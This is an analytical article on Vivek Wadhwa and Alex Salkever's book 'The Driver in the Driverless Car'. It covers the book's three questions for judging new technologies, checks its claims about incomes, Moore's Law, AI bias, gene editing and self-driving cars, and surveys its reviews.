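# "The Driver in the Driverless Car" by Vivek Wadhwa and Alex Salkever: argument, reception and record

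## The book's starting argument: accelerating technology forces a choice

*The Driver in the Driverless Car* is a popular book about how societies should decide which new technologies to accept, and on what terms. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur turned academic and columnist, wrote it with Alex Salkever, a technology journalist and executive, and Berrett-Koehler published it in April 2017. It covers exponential technologies, whose performance for a given price doubles at regular intervals, as that of computer chips has. Wadhwa and Salkever argue that these technologies now advance faster than people can absorb them, that they could bring either shared abundance or violent breakdown, and that ordinary citizens have a say in which.

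Wadhwa told WRAL TechWire, a North Carolina news site, that he spent two and a half years writing and rewriting the book. During that time he grew worried that Silicon Valley was leaving the rest of the world behind. After the 2016 American election, he said, "the dystopia started happening even faster than I expected."

Wadhwa narrates the whole book, writing about his Tesla, his heart attack and his house near Stanford, which draws almost no power from the grid. The 2017 title page credits Wadhwa "with" Salkever, while the second edition of *The Driver in the Driverless Car* (2019) credits Wadhwa "and" Salkever. In a new preface to that edition, Wadhwa explained that Salkever had done much of the research and writing, and that they had kept a single voice to make the stories clearer.

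The title comes from a scene in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters. Wadhwa is out walking when a tiny car stops at an intersection with a passenger but, as far as he can see, no driver. It waits for a pedestrian and then drives on. He is "both amazed and unsettled", although he already knew about the technology and had described a Google prototype with no steering wheel in *Soon humans won't be trusted to drive cars* (Wadhwa, 2014). For Wadhwa, the car represents a wider unease, in which people welcome a better future but fear losing control of their lives to it. Berrett-Koehler's description of *The Driver in the Driverless Car* extends the metaphor by saying that people whose hands are off the wheel can still decide where the car goes.

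### Two futures

Wadhwa writes in the introduction that "we will, jointly, choose one of two possible futures." In the Star Trek future, technology meets everyone's wants and needs, and people spend their lives on knowledge and the betterment of humankind. In the Mad Max future, joblessness, the end of privacy, eugenics and worsening inequality lead civilization to destroy itself. These problems could make societies so unstable that they lose the technical progress that caused them. Wadhwa compares this to Europe after the fall of Rome, when much of Rome's hard-won knowledge disappeared.

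Chapter 3, *How Change Will Affect Us Personally and Why Our Choices Matter*, opens with a world where people print their food at home, call a driverless car by phone and have almost unlimited energy, and where jobs no longer exist. Wadhwa and Salkever then describe the same world as one of mass unemployment for doctors, lawyers, waiters and accountants. The machines are the same in both descriptions, and the difference is who gets the output. In a Blogcritics interview, *Vivek Wadhwa and Alex Salkever*, they say that tens of millions of jobs will go and that a society that manages the loss equitably can reach a future like Star Trek, while "the alternative is Mad Max."

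The choice is narrower than it first sounds, because Wadhwa and Salkever treat the upheaval itself as certain. They leave open how widely people share the gains, whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and how dependent people become, and from these they draw the three questions that organize the rest of the book. The introduction mentions bans on certain technologies but no general slowdown. Choosing "jointly" between Star Trek and Mad Max would also mean thousands of separate decisions by companies, legislatures and customers, with no single vote. Whether these add up to a real choice depends on institutions that Wadhwa himself describes as "drowning in a sea of change".

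### The anger of 2016

Chapter 1 is about politics. Wadhwa starts from the fury of the 2016 presidential campaign, among supporters of Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton alike, and finds the same rage in Britain's vote to leave the European Union and in the rise of the German far right. (He credits the German party with seats in the Bundestag, which Alternative for Germany won only in September 2017, after the book came out.)

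Wadhwa traces the rage to a feeling of powerlessness that has grown since computers entered daily life. Phone menus replaced customer-service staff, robots reduced factory jobs, and software began to do some of the work of lawyers. Middle-class wages stagnated over the same years, while technology employees and Wall Street prospered. Wadhwa argues that people judge their lives by comparing themselves with others, so they overlook their bigger houses and powerful smartphones, and they blame politicians and banks. He expects the blame to shift. Protesters in Paris had attacked Uber drivers, and he asks whom they will attack once the cars have no drivers.

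Wadhwa and Salkever write that "In the United States, real incomes have been falling for decades," which is wrong for household income. The official series, FRED's *Real Median Household Income in the United States* (2026), starts at $61,910 in 1984 and reaches $77,230 in 2016, both in 2025 dollars, a rise of about 25%. The median did fall from $73,760 in 1999 to $69,070 in 2011, and it was still 4% below its 1999 level in 2014, so an author drafting the chapter in 2015 had some reason for pessimism. The recovery was already under way when the book appeared, and the median reached $87,460 in 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026).

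Wage data give the claim more support. The Congressional Research Service's *Real Wage Trends, 1979 to 2017* (2018) found that the median wage rose slightly overall but fell for men. Its update, *Real Wage Trends, 1979 to 2019* (2020), found that over forty years the median hourly wage rose 8.8% overall and fell 3.0% for men, while the wage at the 90th percentile rose 41.3%. Among workers with a high-school diploma or less, wages fell at every level.

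Whether wages appear to have risen or fallen can depend on the start year, the workers included and the price index. Conversable Economist (2019) quotes a calculation by Reeves, Pulliam and Schobert on wages at the 20th percentile. Those wages grew 23% when measured from 1990 with women included and one standard price index, but fell 13% when measured from 1979 for men only with a different index.

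Two pages later, Wadhwa partly withdraws the claim, granting that Americans are not materially worse off than they were forty years ago. His argument doesn't need the claim, because it rests on relative position, and the data support him on that. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) reports that average income before transfers and taxes grew in every fifth of the population between 1979 and 2022, but the share going to the top 1% doubled, from 9% to 18%. The lowest fifth fares better once transfers and taxes are counted. Using the same data, the Tax Foundation reports that average income after transfers and taxes doubled for the lowest fifth, grew by about 65% for the middle three fifths and grew by 144% for the top fifth.

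It is harder to establish whether computers caused the widening gap and whether the gap caused the anger. The Congressional Research Service lists technological change as one likely influence on wages, along with trade, a declining real minimum wage and weaker unions, but does not try to measure their separate effects. Wadhwa introduces his diagnosis with "in my opinion". Chapter 1 contains no survey of voters and no comparison of places that computers changed more with places they changed less. His explanation of 2016 is plausible, but he offers little reason to prefer it to rival explanations.

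### From taxis to Moore's Law

Chapter 2 describes the conditions under which a technology overturns an industry. The first is widespread dissatisfaction. People dislike taxis, cable companies, electric utilities and much of the medical system, and Wadhwa and Salkever see some mix of heavy regulation, near-monopoly and powerful special interests behind each.

Dissatisfaction is not enough, as Wadhwa and Salkever show with two stories from London. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, thrilled its passengers, but it cost too much to run, its sonic boom angered people on the ground, and nobody found a way to make it affordable for most people. Addison Lee, a car service, took bookings by text message and dispatched its drivers by computer, which is roughly Uber's business, but it stayed in London. The private-equity firm Carlyle bought it for an estimated £300 million, while investors in late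 2016 valued Uber at around $70 billion. Wadhwa and Salkever attribute the difference to Uber's global ambition from the first day. That explanation is about management, and it doesn't quite fit a chapter that goes on to trace all the big disruptions to computer chips.

Wadhwa and Salkever cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, and give that interval as eighteen months. Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject records that Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder for whom the law is named, gave different figures. In 1965 he predicted a doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) adds that Moore insisted he had never said eighteen months, and that the actual pace over forty years was about twenty-four months.

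Over decades, the small difference between doubling every eighteen months and doubling every two years compounds into a very large one. The Computer History Museum's timeline entry *2015* lists 2,300 transistors for an Intel chip of 1971 and 8 billion for an Nvidia chip of 2015. That is a little under 22 doublings in 44 years, or about one every two years. Doubling every eighteen months would have produced a chip with about 1.6 trillion transistors by 2015.

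Wadhwa and Salkever then widen the claim by drawing on Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. Under his law of accelerating returns, the basic measures of information technology follow predictable exponential curves. Moore's Law is one example, and another is Internet traffic, which by Kurzweil's measure doubles about every 1.25 years. The key corollary, they write, is that once computers can process a field's material, that field becomes an information technology and the law applies to it too.

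Their example is the human genome. When the biochemist Craig Venter's team had decoded 1% of it, doubters complained of slow progress, and Kurzweil replied that the work was halfway done. Fortune reports that Kurzweil told the story about the public Human Genome Project, which had finished 1% after seven of its fifteen planned years. If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows from a to b in T × log₂(b/a) years. Growing from 0.01% to 1% therefore takes as many doublings as growing from 1% to 100%, which is log₂(100), or about 6.6. At one doubling a year, the project would pass 100% in the seventh year after reaching 1%. A straight-line forecast from 1% in seven years would have put the finish about 700 years away.

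"Halfway" here means halfway in time, counted from 0.01%. Counted from 0.0001%, the same team would have been two-thirds of the way. The calculation holds only if the doubling continues, which is what the skeptics doubted. Kurzweil was right about the genome, but nobody could have known that in advance from the formula.

Wadhwa and Salkever acknowledge that no single technology doubles forever. Each follows an S-curve: growth starts slowly, speeds up, and flattens as the technology nears its limits. Transistors cannot shrink below the size of an atom, and the book quotes Intel and IBM as expecting only five to ten more years of Moore's Law. In Kurzweil's account, exponential growth continues because a new S-curve starts when the old one flattens. Computing has passed through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. If each new curve arrives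 on time and has a ceiling a constant factor above the last, the chain of S-curves approximates a smooth exponential.

Both conditions matter, and the evidence for them comes from five successive computing technologies. Wadhwa and Salkever list candidates for the sixth, including stacked 3-D chips, graphene, carbon nanotubes and quantum computers. They acknowledge that there "may be some temporary slowdowns" as new technologies start along their curves, but they do not say how long a slowdown might last. Moore was less confident, remarking in 2003 that "no exponential change continues forever."

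### Does cheaper computing speed up every field?

Chapter 2's boldest claim is that the falling cost of computers will drive amazing changes "in every field that is exposed to technology; that is, in every field". The record strongly supports this for some fields. Sequencing a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and roughly $1,000 by the time the book appeared. The price halved about once a year; at the two-year pace of Moore's Law, it would still have been near $400,000. In chess, Kurzweil calculated that computers would be fast enough to beat the best human player by about 1998, a year later than it happened. In Kenya, the M-Pesa network let millions of people without bank accounts send money by mobile phone. Its product is also information, since a payment is a change in a record.

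Medicine shows where this step in the argument fails. Reading DNA became cheap, but cures did not follow at the same speed. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes the New York Times reporter Nicholas Wade, who found ten years after the first draft of the genome that medicine had "yet to see any large part of the promised benefits". After sequencing a patient's DNA, researchers still have to learn which letters matter, make a drug and test it in people. A trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, however fast the computers are. If computation takes up a fifth of a project's time, making it instantaneous shortens the project by only a fifth.

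Law can hold a technology back in the same way, even as chips get faster. *Notes on Autonomous Cars* recounts that a Google car once drove a legally blind man to a Taco Bell, but California's early statute on self-driving cars required a licensed driver in the driver's seat.

One complaint in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, is that Kurzweil picks his examples and ignores the many technologies that broke his law. A reply on the same page fairly objects that the complaint is not much use without specifics. Wadhwa and Salkever provide one. Aircraft designers have had ever better computers for half a century, yet passengers now cross the Atlantic more slowly than they did on Concorde. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil says that most inventors fail, even when their inventions work, because the market's "enabling forces" are not in place at the right time.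 The corollary is safer in a weaker form. Cheap computing speeds up the information-handling part of a field, and the slowest remaining part then limits how fast the field advances.

### Slow laws and public pressure

Wadhwa and Salkever open Chapter 4, *If Change Is Always the Answer, What Are the Questions?*, by arguing that technology now changes much faster than regulation, law and politics can respond. They consider this gap new, although people have always introduced technology without waiting for permission. The robber barons built railroads without asking, and office workers brought in personal computers without telling the I.T. department.

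Wadhwa had been making this case for years. His MIT Technology Review column, *Laws and Ethics Can't Keep Pace with Technology*, gives good examples. An American employer who asks an applicant about religion risks legal trouble, but can look up the applicant's beliefs on social media. A lender may not discriminate by race, but can turn someone down because that person's Facebook friends pay their bills late. Wadhwa (2016), in *Benefit or Bane?*, went further, writing that the gaps between technology and law are "expanding exponentially". He offers no measure of the gap, and his own history weakens the claim, since he notes that copyright law came some 300 years after the printing press, which shows that law was very slow long before computers.

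Wadhwa and Salkever propose that an informed public tell its leaders what it wants. In the Blogcritics interview, they say leaders will not act well unprompted because politicians do not understand technology and because they serve the companies that fund them. Informed citizens can explain technology to legislators who do not understand it, but legislators who understand it and still vote with their donors have to fear losing their seats before they will act differently.

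The example in chapter 1 is of the second kind. In 2012 Congress was considering the Stop Online Piracy Act and the Protect IP Act, which aimed to make it harder to share music and films online. Millions of people emailed and phoned, and politicians changed sides overnight, even though the entertainment industry had spent many millions of dollars on lobbying. This is a real case of public pressure beating money, but the citizens had wealthy allies. Google also campaigned against the bills, and Wikipedia closed its English-language site for a day. The endnotes to *The Driver in the Driverless Car* cite the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which was itself one of the campaigners, for the episode.

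The protesters also wanted Congress not to act, which is much easier to achieve than getting it to pass a law. Chapter 4 describes a lack of laws, and fixing that means passing rules that technology companies may oppose. Car safety is a closer precedent. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits safety campaigners and better engineering with helping to make cars safer. The article opens with a man killed by a cab in New York in September 1899, but American road deaths did not peak until the 1970s, at more than 50,000 a year.

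## The three questions and the answers the book gives

Wadhwa and Salkever offer three questions to help citizens decide what they think of a new technology before they tell legislators what to do about it. Wadhwa explained why he chose the questions in a December 2016 column that WRAL TechWire carried.

The first question is "Does the technology have the potential to benefit everyone equally?" Wadhwa's reason for it is the anger of voters and the loss of jobs he expects. If machines supply what everyone needs, he argues, people will still have to adjust to life without work, but they won't be desperate. Next comes "What are the risks and the rewards?" Most people will want self-driving cars and robotic assistants, but the manufacturers could spy through them, and the machines might become more intelligent than the people who built them. The last is "Does the technology more strongly promote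 autonomy or dependence?" Autonomy here means people's control over their own lives, and Wadhwa does not want robots to become "like recreational drugs". (Bookwire's catalogue entry for *The Driver in the Driverless Car* misprints the final word as "independence", which leaves nothing to choose between.)

The questions are also the titles of Parts Two to Four. Part Two, on equal benefit, covers AI, education and medicine. Part Three, on risks and rewards, covers robots, privacy and security, drones, and genetics. Part Four, on autonomy, covers self-driving vehicles, connected household devices, additions to the human body, and cheap energy and food. The second edition adds a chapter on quantum computing to Part Four.

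C. Hollis Crossman, who reviewed the book on Goodreads, complained that discussion of each question strays outside the part of the book devoted to it, and that Wadhwa moves on when an answer gets difficult. The index to the second edition supports the first complaint, since it lists a passage on autonomy and dependence in the AI chapter, which is in Part Two. The book reviewer Mal Warwick read Wadhwa as asking all three questions of every technology, and counted only two, self-driving vehicles and solar power, that won unreserved approval.

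### Equal benefit

In a passage that Crossman quotes, Wadhwa and Salkever write that AI will treat people alike whatever their wealth or race, "if developed correctly". Wadhwa gave an example in a podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *The Driver in the Driverless Car with Vivek Wadhwa* (2017). He said that American police are more likely to search a driver with "the wrong color of skin", that courts are more likely to jail that driver, and that AI judges would discriminate less. He added, "This AI is not moral, it is simply looking at raw data".

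The two views are hard to hold together because the data come from the justice system he was criticizing. If police search black drivers more often, they will record more offenses among black drivers, and software that learns from those records will rate them as a greater risk, even if nobody writes prejudice into the code. Alejandro Teruel, who reviewed the book on Goodreads in 2021, makes the same point about machines that learn from badly chosen examples, and recommends Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a popular book on harmful algorithms.

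Another Goodreads reader brings up Amazon's software for picking the best job candidates, which favored men and was trained on more men's résumés than women's. The reader doubts that the software was sexist, since the men may have been better suited to the jobs. That is possible, but Amazon could not have settled the question from the résumés alone if earlier managers had preferred men when they hired. It would have needed a separate measure of how good the candidates were. Wadhwa and Salkever's claim therefore depends mostly on the condition "if developed correctly". Unless they specify how to check that condition, they can dismiss any biased system as badly developed.

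Wadhwa and Salkever argue that software developers earn more when more people use their product, so they have a motive to share it with rich and poor alike, as Facebook did by giving its service away. Teruel replies that this misrepresents Facebook's business, and points to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. Facebook charges advertisers for access to its users. Rich and poor users get the same free product, but that doesn't mean they benefit equally, or that either group benefits as much as Facebook.

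Chapter 6 applies the question to schools. Wadhwa and Salkever imagine an AI tutor called Clifford, which *Utopia or Dystopia?*, a review in the engineering-education magazine ASEE Prism, describes. Clifford tracks a teenager's interest, fatigue and confusion. When the student takes an interest in the pyramids, Clifford builds geometry lessons around them and adds a virtual-reality tour. A human coach answers questions, recommends reading and handles the physical side of the lessons. In a later version of the story, ISPR's *The future of education is virtual*, Clifford teaches bookish children on tablets and gives "visual learners" a headset. A critic at Inside Higher Ed objected to that phrase because it draws on the theory of learning styles, and experiments have found little evidence that matching lessons to a child's style helps. Clifford's usefulness doesn't depend on the theory, since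 a tutor that detects confusion can help any child.

As evidence that every child would get a Clifford, Wadhwa and Salkever cite the work of Sugata Mitra, who gave poor children in New Delhi computers with Internet access and found that they learned as a group and taught one another. His work is a good argument for cheap computers and for letting children learn together, but it is weaker evidence for individual lessons that need sensors, a headset and a paid coach, which rich schools could buy first.

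Teruel also noticed that chapter 6 undercuts the book's answer to joblessness. Wadhwa and Salkever suggest that people without jobs might find satisfaction in teaching, music and the arts. But they end chapter 6 by claiming that robots can teach, possibly better than humans where the curriculum is structured, and in chapter 5 they expect AI to compose music and write poetry. People could still do these things for pleasure, as they still play chess, but they would have trouble earning a living from them.

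Wadhwa and Salkever told Blogcritics that AI assistants would take over the doctor's role and advise people on their health. In the second edition, Wadhwa describes a device he has at home that already does part of this. The HealthCube is the size of a phone book, takes a twelve-lead electrocardiogram, and tests for blood sugar, cholesterol and troponin, a protein linked to heart attacks. It sends the results to his phone almost at once. Equal benefit is more plausible in medicine than in the other two chapters, because such a device could bring hospital tests to a village that has no doctor. But a villager with a high troponin reading would still need a hospital, which cheaper software would not provide.

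### Risks and rewards

In chapter 8 Wadhwa asks whether robots should kill people. He starts from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, released in 2015. Its signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to Asaro's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the letter called for an international ban on offensive weapons that could choose and fire on targets without meaningful human control, and some 1,500 researchers signed it in the first week. By 2016 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed, according to Sauer's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016). *ASEE Prism* gives 20,000 signatures in all.

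As an argument against the ban, Wadhwa suggests that robots instructed not to shoot women and children might be safer than frightened, confused soldiers. He asks whether the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American troops killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers, would have happened if robots had been in charge.

My Lai is an awkward example for his argument. Panic does not explain it well, since the soldiers met almost no resistance and many said they were following orders, which a robot would also do. An American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some of the villagers and got several of them out. Obedient robots would not have intervened as he did. A rule that spares women and children also would not protect male civilians. Robots might still commit fewer atrocities than soldiers in some kinds of fighting, but the letter's signatories also warned of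 an arms race in AI weapons, and well-behaved robots would not prevent one.

Wadhwa and Salkever are firmer about control. They want every AI system to have a kill switch, a built-in means for people to shut it down, even if this makes the system less capable. They also say researchers must make sure that engineered organisms outside the lab "can be, for lack of better words, killed on demand", as Crossman quotes them. This is one of the few places where they rank one good above another, since they would give up some of the reward to limit the risk. The ranking does not settle who should control the switch, and a government that could turn off every household robot would have considerable power over the households.

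Gene editing is the one case where Wadhwa wanted the work to stop. In April 2015 Chinese scientists published a paper on their attempts to edit the DNA of human embryos. That September, Wadhwa (2015) called for a "blanket moratorium" in *Why there’s an urgent need for a moratorium on gene editing*. He was worried about germline editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that later generations inherit the change.

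The technique that alarmed him is CRISPR, which scientists adapted from a defense that bacteria use against viruses. A short piece of RNA guides an enzyme, Cas9, to a chosen place in the DNA, where a lab can remove a sequence or insert a new one. Wadhwa put the cost at about $10 for the RNA and $30 or less for the other supplies. He feared malicious users, who might make influenza more potent, but also well-meaning ones. Scientists had until recently dismissed much of the genome as "junk", and then found that some of it switches genes on and off. A researcher who had tidied it away in good faith could have done terrible harm. (He also imagined the side effects of a botched cure spreading "from person to person". An edited human gene passes from parent to child and is not contagious.)

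People who hope to extend human life were furious. Wadhwa told the Carnegie Council that they accused him of condemning children to horrible diseases. He answered, "I didn't say stop it, I said: 'Let's slow down.'" This reply is milder than the column, because a blanket moratorium does stop the work while it lasts.

A better answer from Wadhwa would have been that a child who is already ill needs treatment for the cells of their own body, which a moratorium on germline editing would allow. Many couples who carry an inherited disease can also have doctors test their embryos and implant one without it. The accusation fits only a ban on all human gene editing, and Wadhwa invited it by sometimes using that broader phrase. He also worried about where editing would lead. He asked his interviewer, Joanne Myers, whether she would take a pill to spare her child a dreadful hereditary disease, then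 whether she would remove the family's migraines too, and finally how many IQ points she would like to add. She accepted the first, thought her answer to the second was obvious, and at the third said they were on a slippery slope.

Wadhwa conceded in 2015 that rogue scientists might ignore a moratorium, but thought they would become international pariahs. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. The legal scholar Henry Greely (2019) writes that the public was shocked and saw He as another Frankenstein, much as Wadhwa had predicted, but the prospect of disgrace had not prevented the births. Greely judged the response of scientific leaders insufficient and wanted them to enforce deterrence and require disclosure.

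### Autonomy or dependence

Chapter 13 is about the Internet of Things, the household and personal devices that collect data and share it over the Internet. Wadhwa and Salkever predict, in a passage Crossman quotes, that these devices will help people "learn from our behaviors, manage our environment, and live a richer life". They also see a large invasion of privacy. Wadhwa says he is not looking forward to a bathroom scale that signals his refrigerator to stop ordering cheesecake, and Crossman reports that he is inclined not to buy such devices until there is better regulation.

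The joke is a good test of the question. With the same scale and refrigerator, Wadhwa would have more control over his life if he had set up the scale himself to help him keep to a diet, and less if his health insurer had set it up.

Owners of connected devices also depend on manufacturers to keep intruders out. Wadhwa and Salkever argue that manufacturers have no incentive to do so because there is little regulation and there are no fines, and they cite the toy maker VTech, whose connected dolls proved insecure. Frans Saxén, another Goodreads reviewer, answers that a company's reputation should be incentive enough. Reputation would be a stronger incentive if parents could tell whether a doll was secure before buying it.

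Saxén also notes that Wadhwa admits the third question often has no obvious answer. People depend on electricity and running water, and few feel less free for it. Dependence seems to become a problem when someone else can cut off the supply, raise the price or use the service to watch the customer. The question would be more useful if Wadhwa and Salkever had included these conditions in it.

### The self-driving car under all three questions

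Wadhwa and Salkever discuss self-driving cars in Part Four, but their claims about them bear on every question.

Self-driving cars seem to do well on the question of equal benefit, at least for passengers. Wadhwa told the Carnegie Council that electric self-driving cars would bring the cost of transport to practically zero. In a 2014 column, he looked forward to working or relaxing on the road and to summoning a car by phone instead of owning one. People who cannot drive would gain more than he would.

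*The Driver in the Driverless Car* predicts in its introduction that driverless cars will eliminate the jobs of "millions of Americans", but Wadhwa and Salkever told Blogcritics the number was tens of thousands. Teruel's figure of over three million Americans who drive for a living is consistent with the introduction. A trucker who loses a salary and gains cheap taxi rides has not benefited equally, so the answer is no unless somebody compensates the trucker. Wadhwa agrees that people will need some way to earn money. He dislikes Silicon Valley's idea of a universal basic income, which he calls socialism, and told the Carnegie Council, "I don't have the solutions."

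Safety is the main reward under the second question. Wadhwa predicts that robotic cars will kill only "a tiny fraction" as many people as human drivers, who have killed millions. He also expects the cars to save fuel, because cars that don't crash can do without bumpers and steel cages. Removing these would be dangerous while human drivers still share the road. Trusting the software too early would also be dangerous. ASEE Prism recounts that on his first trip in a Tesla, Wadhwa tried the autopilot after five minutes and within twenty was steering one-handed and reading his e-mail.

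Some people will die in self-driving cars or when hit by them, and the courts will need to know who is liable. Wadhwa says it could be the driver, the owner, the software manufacturer or the hardware manufacturer. He wants society to decide product by product, but he thinks manufacturers should bear substantial liability because the tech industry is "getting a free ride right now".

The introduction also describes a car that can save a busload of children only by driving off a cliff and killing its passenger. Wadhwa thinks people can work such choices out. Teruel asks what the car should do if its passengers include children or pregnant women, or if the bus is full of pensioners, and whether the programmers, the company, an insurer or the law should decide. The book offers no answer. Such dilemmas will come up far less often than ordinary crashes, but they point to a real difficulty with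 adding up risks and rewards. If human drivers would kill a hundred people in a town over some period and self-driving cars would kill ten, the total shows ninety fewer deaths, but not that some of the ten may be pedestrians whom a human driver would not have hit.

Wadhwa and Salkever are enthusiastic on the question of autonomy. In Saxén's summary, Wadhwa ranks self-driving cars among the greatest increases in autonomy in human history. Yet the introduction calls learning to drive a symbol of freedom and power, and predicts a debate over whether people should be allowed to drive at all. Warwick reports that Wadhwa foresees the end of private vehicles, with cars traveling at 200 miles an hour guided by roadside sensors. Such a system would give a blind passenger much more freedom but take some away from anyone living where the fleet operator finds it unprofitable to send cars.

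### When the answers conflict

The driverless car does badly on jobs, well on safety and unevenly on autonomy, and Wadhwa favors it. He may be right, but his conclusion does not follow from the three questions, because he and Salkever do not say how to weigh the answers, what threshold a technology has to reach, or what to do when it passes one question and fails another.

The three questions don't help people who agree about a technology's effects but disagree about which matter more. Myers told Wadhwa that Nitin Gadkari, India's minister for road transport, had refused to allow driverless cars in the country because they would put people out of work. Wadhwa answered that Gadkari was "smoking something", that India needed the cars more than America did because its roads were chaotic and deadly, and that "You can't stop technology." Both men could agree that the cars would save lives and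 destroy jobs, but they differ over which matters more. Wadhwa's claim that technology can't be stopped is also hard to reconcile with his campaign to pause germline editing, which assumes that people can stop a technology, at least for a while.

Society could reconcile the two positions by pausing a technology when a mistake would be irreversible and pass to future generations, and otherwise letting it go ahead and compensating the losers. This principle would fit most of what Wadhwa recommends, but he and Salkever do not state it as a rule. They told Blogcritics that "Fairness and equality are at the heart of these questions", which suggests that they give fairness and equality priority. Doing so would mean settling the drivers' compensation before the cars arrive.

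The wording of the first question is also a problem. Almost any technology has the "potential" to benefit everyone, and Wadhwa said so about most of them to the Carnegie Council. But hardly any could benefit everyone "equally", since even clean water does more for people who had none. Whether a technology passes therefore usually depends on which word the reader stresses.

Teruel would rewrite all three questions. He thinks the first is biased toward a favorable answer, and would also ask whether a technology could benefit a few people and strengthen inequality, or harm a significant minority. He would add costs to the second, and ask who bears the risks and who gets the rewards. For the third, he would ask who gains autonomy and who becomes dependent, and whether people depend on the technology itself or, through it, on somebody else. A commuter, for example, can depend on a car, which may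 break down, and also on the company that sets its fares. Repairs and spare vehicles deal with breakdowns, but dependence on the company calls for competition or regulation. Teruel's amendments are useful because they make it harder to count a gain for one group as a gain for everybody.

Wadhwa and Salkever would probably reply that they never meant the questions to produce verdicts. Wadhwa calls them a "filter" in his WRAL TechWire column, and the book's introduction gives everyone a role in "deciding where the lines should be drawn". When Myers pressed him on the morality of AI, he turned the question back to her and said he didn't know the answer. Elsewhere he has claimed more for the questions. *Technology could be the best or worst thing that happened to inequality* (Wadhwa, 2016) restates them as goals, including one to "minimize the dependence that technologies create". His LinkedIn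 course *Vivek Wadhwa on Technology and Doing What Is Right*, listed on Class Central, offers them as a way to make the right decision under uncertainty.

The questions are a good agenda for a public meeting. Gadkari would have had to discuss road deaths, and Wadhwa would have had to discuss drivers. The meeting would still have to vote, though, and Wadhwa's examples of choice are mostly purchases. People can refuse to buy a chatbot, leave Facebook or turn down a latte delivered by drone. A pedestrian cannot refuse other people's self-driving cars in the same way, and nobody can opt out of a neighbor's engineered virus.

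## Reviews, reader criticism and the second edition

Most reviewers in 2017 liked the book, mainly because it covers many technologies briefly and gives readers something to argue about. The most detailed criticism came from reader reviews on Goodreads.

### Prizes, notices and endorsements

The *Financial Times* and the consultancy McKinsey longlisted the book for their 2017 Business Book of the Year, along with 16 others (Roush, *Enrich, Kolhatkar on long list for FT/McKinsey Business Book of the Year*, 2017). It did not make the shortlist of six. The eight judges disagreed so much that they had to vote on the shortlist for the first time in the award's history, according to Porchlight Books' *The 2017 FT & McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award Shortlist* (2017). The winner was Amy Goldstein's *Janesville*, about a small American town where General Motors closed a factory (McKinsey,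 *Place matters*, 2017). Wadhwa's chapter on the anger of 2016 lacks this kind of close study of a town that lost its jobs.

Foreword Reviews, a magazine that covers independent presses, gave Wadhwa and Salkever an honorable mention for science in its 2017 awards. (Its summary of the book has the choice as "Star Wars or Mad Max".)

In a short notice for *Nature*, extracted on Penguin Random House's sales page, Barbara Kiser warns that readers "may not all share" the book's "enthusiasm for autonomous vehicles" but thinks its analyses "add nuance to the debate". Clive Cookson, choosing summer science books for the *Financial Times*, wrote that it would be hard to find another review of technological advance that covered so much ground "so succinctly — and at times so provocatively". The newspaper's longlist entry calls the book "succinct and provocative", which is so similar that the two may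 be one opinion. OverDrive's library listing quotes a third compliment from the *Financial Times*, "excellent and wide-ranging review". Much of the best press therefore came from one newspaper. Publishers also choose extracts to sell copies, and Kiser's comment about self-driving cars is the only reservation in these.

Endorsements are weaker evidence than reviews, because a publisher collects them from well-known people to promote a book and leaves out unfavorable ones. The sales page for Wadhwa and Salkever's book has six, and some of the endorsers had a stake in its ideas or a connection to Wadhwa. Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns supports chapter 2, wrote that the book "articulately and insightfully" examines both the promise and the peril of those returns. Peter Diamandis, who called it a "clear and authoritative blueprint", co-founded Singularity University, where Wadhwa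 had done some of his research. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, also endorsed the book, and his own book later appeared on the same prize longlist as Wadhwa and Salkever's.

Kofi Annan, the former United Nations secretary-general, wrote that Wadhwa demonstrates the need for "a new system of governance". That description is generous, since the book's three questions are for citizens to ask and Wadhwa and Salkever do not design such a system. The Kofi Annan Foundation's 2017 summer book club then picked the book as the one that had "impressed me the most" of the year's reading so far. Annan chaired the foundation, so the two endorsements are not independent.

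### The longer reviews

Robin Tatu, who reviewed the book for ASEE Prism, finds its value in discussions that push readers to "acknowledge and debate technology's incursions" into their lives and societies. Tatu expects skeptics to challenge the "idealized vision of future education", especially Wadhwa's suggestion that everyone will have it. The review also raises a psychological problem: people will have to trust their lives to a self-driving car and give up the independence and excitement of controlling a dangerous machine. Wadhwa got used to his Tesla's autopilot within minutes, but someone who buys a Tesla and writes about the future for a living is probably not typical. (Tatu was *Prism*'s senior editorial consultant and mentions that Wadhwa contributed to the magazine, so this was not a hostile reader.)

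Patricia Gale came to a similar verdict in Blogcritics' *Book Review*, recommending the book for "spurring us to question, not just accept". Gale highlights Wadhwa and Salkever's warning that people adopt new products because they wrongly assume some institution is checking them. Regulators can't keep up, so users have to protect themselves, for instance by guarding their personal information. This is sensible advice for someone buying a voice assistant, but it is less useful against a data breach at a hospital, where the patient has no control over security.

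Mal Warwick gave the book five stars. He wrote that Wadhwa starts from the same exponential formula as Kurzweil but "paints an almost symmetrical portrait" of technology's promise and its potential for harm, whereas Kurzweil and Diamandis are "unreservedly optimistic". Warwick was more skeptical about particular forecasts, such as 200-mile-an-hour cars.

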